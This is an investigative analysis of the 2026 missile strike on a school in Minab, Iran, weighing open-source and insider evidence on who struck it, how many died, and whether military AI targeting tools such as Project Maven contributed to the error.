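
Videos of the ruined school were circulating on the messaging service Telegram within hours, along with a claim that the Revolutionary Guard had bombed it. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School*, a journalist who has long used open-source material to cover Iran examined the first videos and rejected that claim. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in early March, arguing that its munitions had "no accuracy whatsoever".

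The damage did not appear to come from a single stray missile. Amnesty found at least 12 damaged or destroyed structures on the base as well as the school, whose roof had collapsed flat, as happens when a weapon strikes from above. By 7 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. Israel's military said it was not aware of any strikes there, but the US military had already indicated that its own forces were operating in the area. On 2 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Navy had fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran on the day of the attack, and on 4 March he showed reporters a map of US and Israeli strikes that included Minab.

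On 8 March the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of a missile hitting the base. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school* reports that Bellingcat's Trevor Ball geolocated a three-second clip of it to an area near the school and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States had in this war. AP and NPR also geolocated the clip. According to NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), NPR placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street and matched details such as the sign at the entrance to a clinic on the base. Eight munitions experts who reviewed the footage for the Post agreed that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk.

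Many people took the clip to prove more than it did. Amnesty noted that the missile in it did not hit the school, and that grey smoke was already rising from the north-eastern part of the compound, where the school stood. The clip therefore showed only that the United States had struck the base, which nobody in Washington had firmly denied after Caine's map.

Iranian state television then showed pieces of a missile it said had landed on the school. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* describes how The New York Times compared them with pieces of Tomahawks from Yemen in the portal's archive. An electrical component and a circuit board matched, and the serial numbers fitted the Pentagon's labelling system. But nobody outside Iran could confirm where the pieces had come from, and state television had a strong motive to say they came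 from the school.

By 9 March, outsiders had a strong but indirect case that the United States had carried out the strike. They had evidence of a US weapon next door that day, and a single attack seemed to have destroyed both the school and the base, but they had no footage of the missile that hit the school. Two days later, news organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had reached the same conclusion.

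### What old satellite images showed

Amnesty and the Post both used change detection, but over 13 years instead of a few days. In Amnesty's image of 20 October 2013, the building stands inside the base's perimeter wall, with raised guard posts nearby. In its image of 28 October 2016, new walls cut off the north-eastern corner, three gates open to the outside, and two of the guard posts are gone. The Post's reporters and outside experts used images taken between those dates to place the wall in 2015 and the separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016.

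Later images provide evidence that the building was a school, which the wall alone does not show. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. In images from 2017 and 2018, Amnesty saw painted walls and grounds resembling those at other schools in the area. It also saw people outside the entrances on school days between 2023 and 2025. An image from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows people standing in front of the building. Amnesty could not establish when the building was converted, but a representative of Iran's teachers' unions told it that the building had once been the base's command headquarters.

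These images bear on whether the school was part of the military base, a point that some American commentary blurred. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, repeats a description of the school as located on an "active" cruise missile base. But a wall had separated the two since 2016 at the latest, and pupils did not enter through the base. Amnesty criticised Iran for leaving a school so close to a military target, but being close to the target does not make the school part of it.

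Amnesty International also measured about 74 metres on the imagery between the school and the nearest structure targeted on the base. A Tomahawk normally lands within several metres of its programmed coordinates, so a near miss is unlikely, and Amnesty concluded that the strike had directly targeted the school building. Because the building had once belonged to the base, Amnesty suspected that outdated intelligence was the cause. The first Pentagon leaks had already suggested this, so Amnesty's guess was not entirely independent.

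### Two waves of missiles

On 27 March Bellingcat published *Two Waves of Bombing*, a study of two more videos, both released by Iran's foreign ministry. According to the study, the first was filmed from just over 2.5 kilometres away and shows at least 10 missiles hitting the area. They landed within about 50 seconds, according to MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab*, a summary on the blog of a company that sells jet flights. The second video, filmed from a different direction, shows missiles striking the clinic and at least two other buildings on the base.

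Bellingcat used the position of the sun to time the videos and found that there were two separate attacks, roughly an hour apart according to MiGFlug. Timing footage of the destroyed school the same way suggested that the first wave had hit it. If that gap is right, the second wave struck the base next door while parents were digging through the school's rubble.

The video of the first wave also helps in judging survivors' accounts. Several Iranian reports describe a second missile that killed children who had survived the first, and one source accused the attackers of aiming at survivors. A teacher in the schoolyard said less than a minute passed between the two explosions, and an 11-year-old pupil remembered a few seconds. Both accounts fit a salvo of ten missiles in 50 seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to watch the first impact and order another. A Red Crescent doctor said instead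 that staff moved pupils to the prayer room and phoned parents before the second explosion. That would have taken several minutes, and the video doesn't support it, although it may not cover every missile.

Nobody has established how many missiles hit the school itself. Airwars records at least two hitting the school and the adjacent pharmacy, which fits what the teacher saw. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions, some of which may have been on the base. AP could not verify the number.

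This is hard to settle from the videos. From 2.5 kilometres away, the 74 metres between the school and the nearest target span at most 1.7 degrees, so smoke from one can hide the other. The ruins are not much better evidence. Amnesty's image of 4 March shows the western half of the school as a pile of rubble, with a new opening in the wall and a path from the base to the debris. Excavators had been at work, and any craters lay under the collapsed building.

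Counts of damaged buildings also differ. NPR's early satellite images showed seven buildings hit, AP counted at least five, and Amnesty found 13, including the school. Amnesty counted both damaged and destroyed structures. Its infrared image also showed large burned areas, so fire may account for part of the difference.

### Counting the dead

The official death toll rose quickly and then fell. Hours after the strike, the state broadcaster reported 40 dead. The next day, the education ministry reported 149 pupils dead, and state media soon settled on a toll of 168, although some reports gave 175. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the toll to 156 after what he called detailed investigations.

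The condition of the bodies probably explains much of the fall in the death toll. A parliamentary health spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of them, and that forensic staff had to use DNA for many. One father recognised his son by his socks. Parts of one body can easily be counted as two people. It is also easier to believe that the revision was honest because it hurt Iran's own publicity, which had made 168 a symbol.

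Airwars tried to build a list of the dead that did not depend on the prosecutor. Its researchers searched for each victim by name in interviews, obituaries, funeral posts and local news, and drew up family trees to connect siblings and parents. They named 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

Airwars also kept the text of an earlier assessment, with a minimum of 152, on the same page. The two figures differ because they come from different stages of the work and because Airwars counts a person named on a government official's list towards its minimum only if an independent source also reports the death. After the prosecutor's announcement, it found such sources for 152 of the 156 victims he reported.

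The breakdown below combines the prosecutor's categories with Airwars' totals and its list of names. Airwars did not publish categories for the adults in its earlier minimum, but its total leaves 35 adults, the same number as in the prosecutor's list.

| Victims | Prosecutor, 9 April | Airwars, earlier minimum | Airwars, current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 120 | 117 | 123 |
| Teachers and other school staff | 26 | 26 | 26 |
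| Parents | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pharmacy technician | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus or taxi driver | 1 | 1 | Upper range only |
| Unborn child | 1 | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Total** | **156** | **152** | **157** |

Three children and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher account for the gap between 156 and 152. Airwars named two of the children for whom it had no independent source, Fatemeh Zahra Raeisi Mirshekar, who was 12, and Mohammad Taha Zayeri-Nial, who was nine. It later added six children to its minimum and moved the driver from the minimum to the upper end of its range, because nobody had found his name and he might already be on the list under it. The range is 157 to 168 killed, with 95 to 111 injured.

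Airwars now lists 123 children, three more than the prosecutor. He may have missed the extra three, or Airwars may have counted a child twice under different spellings of a Persian name. The family trees make such duplicates less likely but don't rule them out. Airwars groups 121 of the children by age, and 63 of those were eight or younger. It places Amirali Jadavi, whose family recovered a single shoe, among the eight-year-olds but states elsewhere that researchers could not find his age.

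Some early errors were still being repeated long after better figures were available. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran said in its first statement on 4 March, reported by TimesLIVE (2026), that most victims appeared to be schoolgirls aged seven to 12. The prosecutor's list had 73 boys and 47 girls. Yet on 20 July a group of UN special rapporteurs (2026) wrote to Israel's government about at least 168 deaths, "almost all of them women and girls". According to the April count, about half of the dead were boys or men.

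### What insiders disclosed

On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry. According to a summary by The Journal, an Irish news site, a Tomahawk hit the school by mistake because US forces bombing the adjacent base had set the coordinates using outdated data. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Post much the same that day.

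The Post's other sources disagreed on the details. One said that the school building itself was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but not whether US forces had missed it or had mistaken the school for it. If the first account is right, the missile went where planners sent it but the building was mislabeled, whereas under the second the label might have been right for a building next door. An Iranian news agency described a workshop in the complex around the school that made furniture and household appliances, so "factory" may once have been an accurate label for part of the complex.

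The Post also explained how such a mistake could go unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an identification number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Responsibility for the school's entry probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command. Three people familiar with the process said that older targets may not have been rechecked because the campaign moved so fast. In the six-step chain from data to action, this is a failure in the stored data that human approval did not catch. It does not show whether an AI system contributed, and a former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that one did.

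In July, AP reported that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as about 2019, seven years before the strike, according to a US official with knowledge of the inquiry. That information did not spread sufficiently between intelligence and military staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know about it. Satellite images indicate that Iran had walled the school off in 2015 or 2016, but the target file was still wrong in 2026.

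The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered in 2022, had been updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and mosques. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff, and the updating stopped. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian harm assessments, told AP that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years to reduce civilian harm, which makes the cuts look more significant.

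The cuts may have removed a last chance to catch the mistake, but nobody has shown that they did. One former official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the changes, but that is an opinion about policy. The analyst's note was several years old when the cuts came, so even at full strength the office had either never seen it or failed to act on it.

Except for Bryant, the main sources for these accounts are anonymous, and several seem to be describing the same inquiry. Agreement among the Times, the Post and AP is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations. Still, the officials were blaming their own side, and their accounts matched what outsiders had seen in satellite images. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

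### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022, and the mission's main task in 2026 was to investigate Iran's repression of protests. Its report A/HRC/63/61 was an "urgent investigation" into crimes connected with the protests that began in December 2025 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). Part of the report covers two strikes on 28 February, the Minab school strike and a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed at least 22 people. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) dates the report's release to Monday 14 September, three days before most newspapers covered it.

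The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in the Minab strike. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) quotes the key paragraph, which defines the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack resulting in loss of life or injury to civilians". The same paragraph states that the evidence included neither a US response to the mission's requests nor a full account of the Pentagon's inquiry. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times.

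*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for Antiwar.com, quotes more of the mission's reasoning. The mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. It considered poor target verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly.

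The mission's support for the stale-data explanation is less independent than it looks. It noted that credible civil society organisations had reached the same view, but they had no access to the target file either. Their view rested on satellite images and, at least after 11 March, on the leaks. The mission added legal weight and a stated standard of proof, but little new evidence about what American planners had in front of them.

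The mission did not produce a new victim count either. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports at least 178 dead across the two strikes. Subtracting the 22 killed in Lamerd leaves 156, the prosecutor's figure.

The legal conclusion has drawn criticism from lawyers who do not dispute the basic facts. Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, published its objection two days after the report became news, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. Lawyers usually call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, but the leaked account describes a precise weapon and a single building that planners had wrongly classed as military. Whether this was indiscriminate depends on how much checking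 the law requires before a commander may rely on a file, and on what the commander knew about the file's age.

### Deliberate or out of date?

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Human Rights Council that the attack was "deliberate and intentional". He argued, as quoted by The New Region, that nobody could believe otherwise of countries that claim to have the most precise weapons and data systems. Al Jazeera's Digital Investigations Unit reached a similar conclusion from public satellite images, in an analysis cited by New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank. The images showed that the school had been visibly separate from the base for ten years, which suggested to Al Jazeera that the attackers had known what they were hitting.

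Araghchi's argument confuses the accuracy of a missile with the accuracy of the information about its target. A missile can land within a few metres of the intended building even if the file describing that building is ten years old. Al Jazeera's argument is better, because anyone who had looked at a recent image would probably have seen a school. It shows what American planners could have known, but satellite images cannot show whether they looked.

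The pattern of damage is some evidence that the strike relied on an outdated file. Iran had also walled the clinic off from the rest of the base, in 2022, and the second wave hit the clinic. The missiles therefore struck two places, the school and the clinic, that a recent map would have shown as separate from the base and an old map would not. An order to attack everything connected with the Guard, including its clinic and its officers' children, might have produced the same pattern, but no evidence of such an order has emerged.

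The analyst's note shows that somebody in the US government knew about the school, which weakens any defence that the mistake was unavoidable. But the official who revealed the note said it had not reached the people choosing targets. If that is true, they did not knowingly attack a school. On the present evidence, stale data is a much more likely explanation than a knowing attack. The target file, with the dates of its images and the names of those who reviewed it, could confirm or refute the stale-data explanation.

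| Finding | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base from 2015 or 2016 | Established by outsiders | Satellite images that Amnesty International and the Washington Post analysed |
| US Tomahawks hit the base on 28 February | Established by outsiders | Videos that Bellingcat and others located; the identification of the missile |
| US forces hit the school | Strong inference by outsiders, later supported by insiders | Timing, weapon and damage; leaks from the preliminary inquiry |
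| The first of two waves hit the school | Probable, from outsiders' work | Sun positions in videos, as analysed by Bellingcat |
| At least 157 people died, 123 of them children | Established by outsiders | Names that Airwars matched to independent sources |
| The school building was on a US target list, possibly as a factory | Known only through insiders | Anonymous sources of the Washington Post |
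| An analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier | Known only through insiders | One anonymous official, quoted by Associated Press |
| The no-strike list was out of date | Known only through insiders | Wes Bryant, on the record, to Associated Press |
| How many munitions hit the school | Unresolved | Accounts of two or three; no usable footage |
| Who approved the target | Unresolved | No public record |
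| Whether the attackers knew it was a school | Contested | Al Jazeera and Iran infer that they did; leaks point to stale data, and the UN mission found recklessness |

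## Can outsiders show that an AI system caused an error?

Outsiders showed that American missiles almost certainly hit the school in Minab, and leaks suggest that the target file was out of date. These findings don't settle whether an AI system was to blame. Public debate often confuses involvement with causation. An AI system was involved if it sorted the data, flagged the target or recommended the strike. It caused the mistake if the mistake would not have happened without it. A system can be heavily involved without causing the mistake, for example when it repeats an error that staff wrote into a file years before.

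### One ruin, several possible causes

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, shows how many tools can be used before a single strike. It tells an openly fictional story in six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. According to the study, the technology in the story is real and advanced armed forces already use it.

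In the story, algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text that, in the software's translation, includes the words "launching soon". Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program scores every resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy and classes anyone with seven or more as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and cannot check the translations. The analyst skips some of the file and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading trucks. Software classes them as military-aged males by their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike.

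An investigator who reached the site the next day would find a wrecked building, burnt trucks and bodies. With enough interviews, they might prove that the dead were civilians, but they still would not know whether the translation, the score or the three-minute limit was at fault. The study is a good guide to what might go wrong, but it does not measure how often any of these tools fail and is not evidence about any real strike.

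Most of the possible causes also existed before AI:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Can it happen without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A file still lists a clinic as a barracks | Yes |
| False detection | Software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher | Yes, people misread images too |
| Bad recommendation | Software ranks a harmless site as urgent | Yes, planning staff can rank badly too |
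| Automation bias | An officer accepts a recommendation that a proper check would have stopped | No, although officers also defer to colleagues |
| Plain human error | Someone mistypes a coordinate | Yes |

### How far a mistake shifts the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

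The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI was involved, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI was not involved.

Suppose an air force strikes 10,000 targets, 6,000 of them recommended by an AI system, and 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong building whether or not AI was involved. There will be 60 mistakes among the AI-recommended strikes and 40 among the rest. An investigator who finds one of these 100 mistakes should think it 60 per cent likely that AI was involved, the same as for a strike picked at random. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the mistake is not evidence for or against AI involvement.

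If strikes that AI recommended go wrong twice as often as others, there will be 120 mistakes against 40, and the probability rises to 75 per cent. But outsiders don't know either error rate, or even which is higher, since software might make fewer mistakes than tired analysts do.

The table below starts from a 60 per cent chance each time. The chances are invented, but they give an idea of how much different kinds of evidence are worth.

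| Evidence | Chance of seeing it with AI | Chance without AI | Probability of AI involvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong building hit, equal error rates | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Wrong building hit, AI twice as error-prone | 2% | 1% | 75% |
| An insider says that AI recommended the target | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| A log entry records the AI recommendation | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| The log has no such entry | 5% | 99% | 7% |
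| A spokesman sees no sign of AI, after an inquiry that never looked for one | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A second insider would raise the 88 per cent to 97 per cent if they had separate knowledge, but would add almost nothing if they had only read the same internal report.

Even the log entry is mostly evidence that AI was involved. In the example where AI doubles the error rate, the 6,000 AI-recommended strikes produce 120 mistakes, about 60 of which would have happened anyway. An investigator could therefore be 99 per cent sure from the log that AI was involved but only about 50 per cent sure that it caused the mistake. The 50 per cent figure assumes that the targets AI recommended were as difficult as the others. If AI was given all the hard targets, the calculation overstates how many of the mistakes it caused.

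### Al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack had killed three American troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the night's targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) connected al-Rawi's death with Moore's statement.

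Outside investigators documented the victim well. Airwars had a file on the strike with 34 sources. Most described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one post listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars included him only in its maximum count of civilian deaths. In December 2024 the US-led coalition accepted that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, but its entry covered both al-Qaim and a site in Syria without specifying where they died. A Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man, whose family the Pentagon had contacted. Airwars then tracked down al-Rawi's family online and obtained a Pentagon condolence letter naming him. This evidence established who he was and that the United States had killed him by mistake.

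The investigators next asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

The first answer is much weaker evidence than it seems. Airwars has reviewed US civilian harm assessments, including more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times, and found that they do not examine the technology used to select a target. If the al-Qaim inquiry was like the others, it would have found no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where the likelihood ratio is 1.

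Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, but the records may also exist without anyone having connected them to the casualty file, or the press office may not have had access to them. An outsider can't tell which explanation is correct, and the family gets the same answer in each case.

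Maven was probably involved, because Moore spoke of the night's targets as a group and, unless she was speaking loosely, its algorithms gave some help with most of them. But al-Rawi's death is weak evidence of an AI error, because he was standing beside the target. If the car was a legitimate target, the software was right to flag it, and the mistake was failing to notice or give enough weight to a man a few metres away. Central Command found no errors in its analysts' vetting or in its estimate of the likely damage to civilians, which would mean he was killed by a process that worked as intended.

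It would also help to know whether the car was a "dynamic" target. According to the Airwars file, an unnamed American official told the news site Arabi21 that a small number of the targets were dynamic, meaning that they appeared as the mission began. Planners have to find such targets quickly, which is where computer vision is most useful. Nobody has disclosed whether the car was one of them.

### Barisha, a clearer case

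In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, American helicopters attacked a vehicle near the village of Barisha. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. This year, the journalist Katrina Manson revealed in her book *Project Maven* that the AI had detected the vehicle, which the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack (recounted in Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

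This account addresses whether the software helped cause the attack as well as whether it was used. If people had missed the vehicle, the attack would probably not have happened without the software. But the software may have made no mistake, since there really was a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the vehicle was wrongly classed as hostile, and it is unclear from the published account whether the software or the commander did so. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. NPR had investigated the attack thoroughly, but outsiders learned of the AI's role only after seven years, from a book based on access to insiders.

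### How often is Maven wrong?

If outsiders knew Maven's error rate, they could at least estimate the likelihood ratio. The best-known figures are from a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, which reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise by the same corps in which software picked out a decommissioned tank on satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

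Accuracy depends heavily on the surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first models scored below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10. Airwars reports that accuracy can also drop below 30 per cent in deserts such as the one in western Iraq, where Al-Qaim lies and weather can change the landscape abruptly.

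These figures are old. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave a range of 30 to 60 per cent in a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, but she cited no new test, and her range matches the older numbers. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap between Maven and human analysts may have closed or reversed.

Maven's 60 per cent accuracy figure would be of little use to an investigator even if it were current. It combines two kinds of failure, missing a real target and mistaking something harmless for one, and only the second gets civilians killed by putting them on a target list. In the worst case for Maven, every failure would be of the second kind and would lead to a strike. Maven would then be wrong 40 per cent of the time and the analysts 16 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. That would raise the starting probability from 60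 to 79 per cent, still well short of proof. In practice, people check the detections before anyone fires, which probably brings the ratio closer to 1.

### Who blames what at Minab

The argument over Minab has been about causation from the start. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They described the naval base as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose well in advance. It had probably been on a list that Central Command built up over decades and military lawyers reviewed. People would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked.

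Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even a web search could have revealed the school. That is reasonable for a program that compares satellite images, which might well have noticed the new wall and gates. But a program that ranks entries in a target database would have passed on the old label faster than people did.

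A mistake can be fairly good evidence that a safeguard was missing, even when it is no evidence of what produced the target. Suppose image comparison catches nine out of ten changes as large as those at the school. A change is then ten times less likely to be missed if somebody ran the comparison than if nobody did. An investigator who first put the chance that somebody ran it at 50 per cent should lower it to about 9 per cent after a miss.

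In September Bloomberg published a long investigation based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays the investigation's main finding, that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, though the newsletter's headline names only AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both articles rely on the same investigation, so they count as one source.

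"Maven recommended the site" can mean different things. CSIS distinguishes Maven's image-recognition software from the Maven Smart System, which draws on it. If the image software had marked the school as a military building, the error would be a false detection. If the platform had moved an old database entry up the list, the false information would have come from people, and the software would have prioritized it. Bloomberg's finding of outdated intelligence fits the second possibility better.

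The accounts from March and September are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People let the file go out of date, software may have recommended the target from that file, and other people trusted the recommendation. Who or what caused the strike depends on which link one imagines changing:

| Change one thing | Would the missiles still have hit the school? |
|---|---|
| Correct the target file | Almost certainly not |
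| Remove Maven's recommendation but keep the file | Unknown. Planners might have chosen the building anyway, or it might have ranked too low for the first day |
| Keep Maven but make reviewers look at recent images | Probably not, since the images showed a school |
| Remove Maven and its speed from the whole campaign | Unknown. Reviewers would have had fewer targets and more time for each |

The last row matters most for AI policy but has the thinnest evidence. The Washington Post's sources said only that older targets may have gone unchecked because of the pace. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported former officials' view that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. If so, AI could have contributed to the strike without producing any wrong output.

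Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain from one version of events. Blaming AI spares the officers who approved the target and the officials who cut the civilian-protection staff, while blaming people spares Palantir and the Pentagon's AI programme. Albergotti's article quotes Project Maven's founding director, Jack Shanahan, although he warns there about relying too much on machines. Khlaaf argues that AI systems often serve to "launder accountability", but she told Democracy Now! that the cause at Minab was still unclear. That admission is more credible because her institute campaigns against military AI.

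When Airwars and The Intercept questioned Palantir for an article on Maven in Somalia, a spokesperson replied in general terms that the company's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. That is true by definition of any AI-assisted decision, so it doesn't establish what caused the error. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. More AI checking would be a sensible response whether the original fault lay with software or with people, so the reform does little to show which was responsible.

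### Gaza and the limits of pattern analysis

The public learned of Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems from Israeli intelligence officers, not from investigators examining rubble. The officers described the systems to journalists at +972 Magazine, which published their accounts in November 2023 and April 2024. According to Airwars's summary of those accounts, the Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so fast that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. One officer described his role as "a stamp of approval" and said he spent 20 seconds on each person, a rate at which one reviewer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours.

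Israel's military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants, and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Several insiders gave detailed accounts against their own side's interest, which makes the general picture believable. But their evidence is about the campaign as a whole, so it raises the probability that AI was involved in any given strike on a home without showing whether the target's name in one particular bombing came from Lavender, an informer or an intercepted call.

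Some AI errors cause no physical damage for outsiders to examine. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In her account, a model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result before someone caught the mistake. Outsiders who study only strikes would never learn of this error, so they can't know how often human checks work.

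Pattern analysis compares many strikes instead of explaining one. Shabibi's work on Somalia is the best example so far, because Manson dates Maven's arrival there to December 2017 and Airwars had already been recording alleged US strikes for years. Bot Mutiny gives figures for the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first two.

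| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

Deaths rose by 54. About 35 of those come from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, that increase could be due to chance. If the counts were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, a gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

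The more serious problem is that other things changed at the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Lawfare reports that special operators in Somalia found the early Maven software useless and disconnected it. If that was common, some of the strikes in the "after" period involved no AI.

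Shabibi concludes that the figures provide no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that they do not show that Maven caused the increase. Which strikes used Maven remains classified.

Gaza is harder still because the war that began in October 2023 differed from earlier ones in its aims and rules as well as its software, which leaves no clean "before" period for comparison. Investigators can still use pattern analysis to test what insiders describe. If officers approved names in 20 seconds, casualty records should contain many victims who shared a name, a phone or a building with a militant. A sudden jump in the number of targets would also fit the Gospel's reported speed, though an army can strike quickly for weeks from a list that people spent years compiling. Such findings would support or weaken the insiders' account of the system,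 but they could not show that the system caused any particular death.

### The records that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is routine, and some of it probably exists. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If those labels stay attached as a product moves through the targeting process, Central Command could answer the al-Qaim question by checking the label.

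| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The target file, with the date of every change and image | Whether stale data preceded any AI output |
| The AI system's inputs, output, confidence score and version | Whether it flagged or recommended this target, and on what information |
| The review log, with times, images opened and objections | Whether people checked the recommendation or only accepted it |
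| The estimate of likely civilian harm | Whether the mistake was about the target or about the people near it |
| Rejected recommendations, and mistakes with and without AI | How often the software and the reviewers are wrong |

With the saved inputs, an auditor could rerun the same version of the software on the old file and on a corrected one. If the recommendation disappeared with the corrected file, stale data caused it. If it stayed, the software would be at fault. The auditor could also give the old file to experienced planners without telling them what the software had recommended. If most of them chose the same building, AI probably made little difference to the choice, though it might still have made the review too short.

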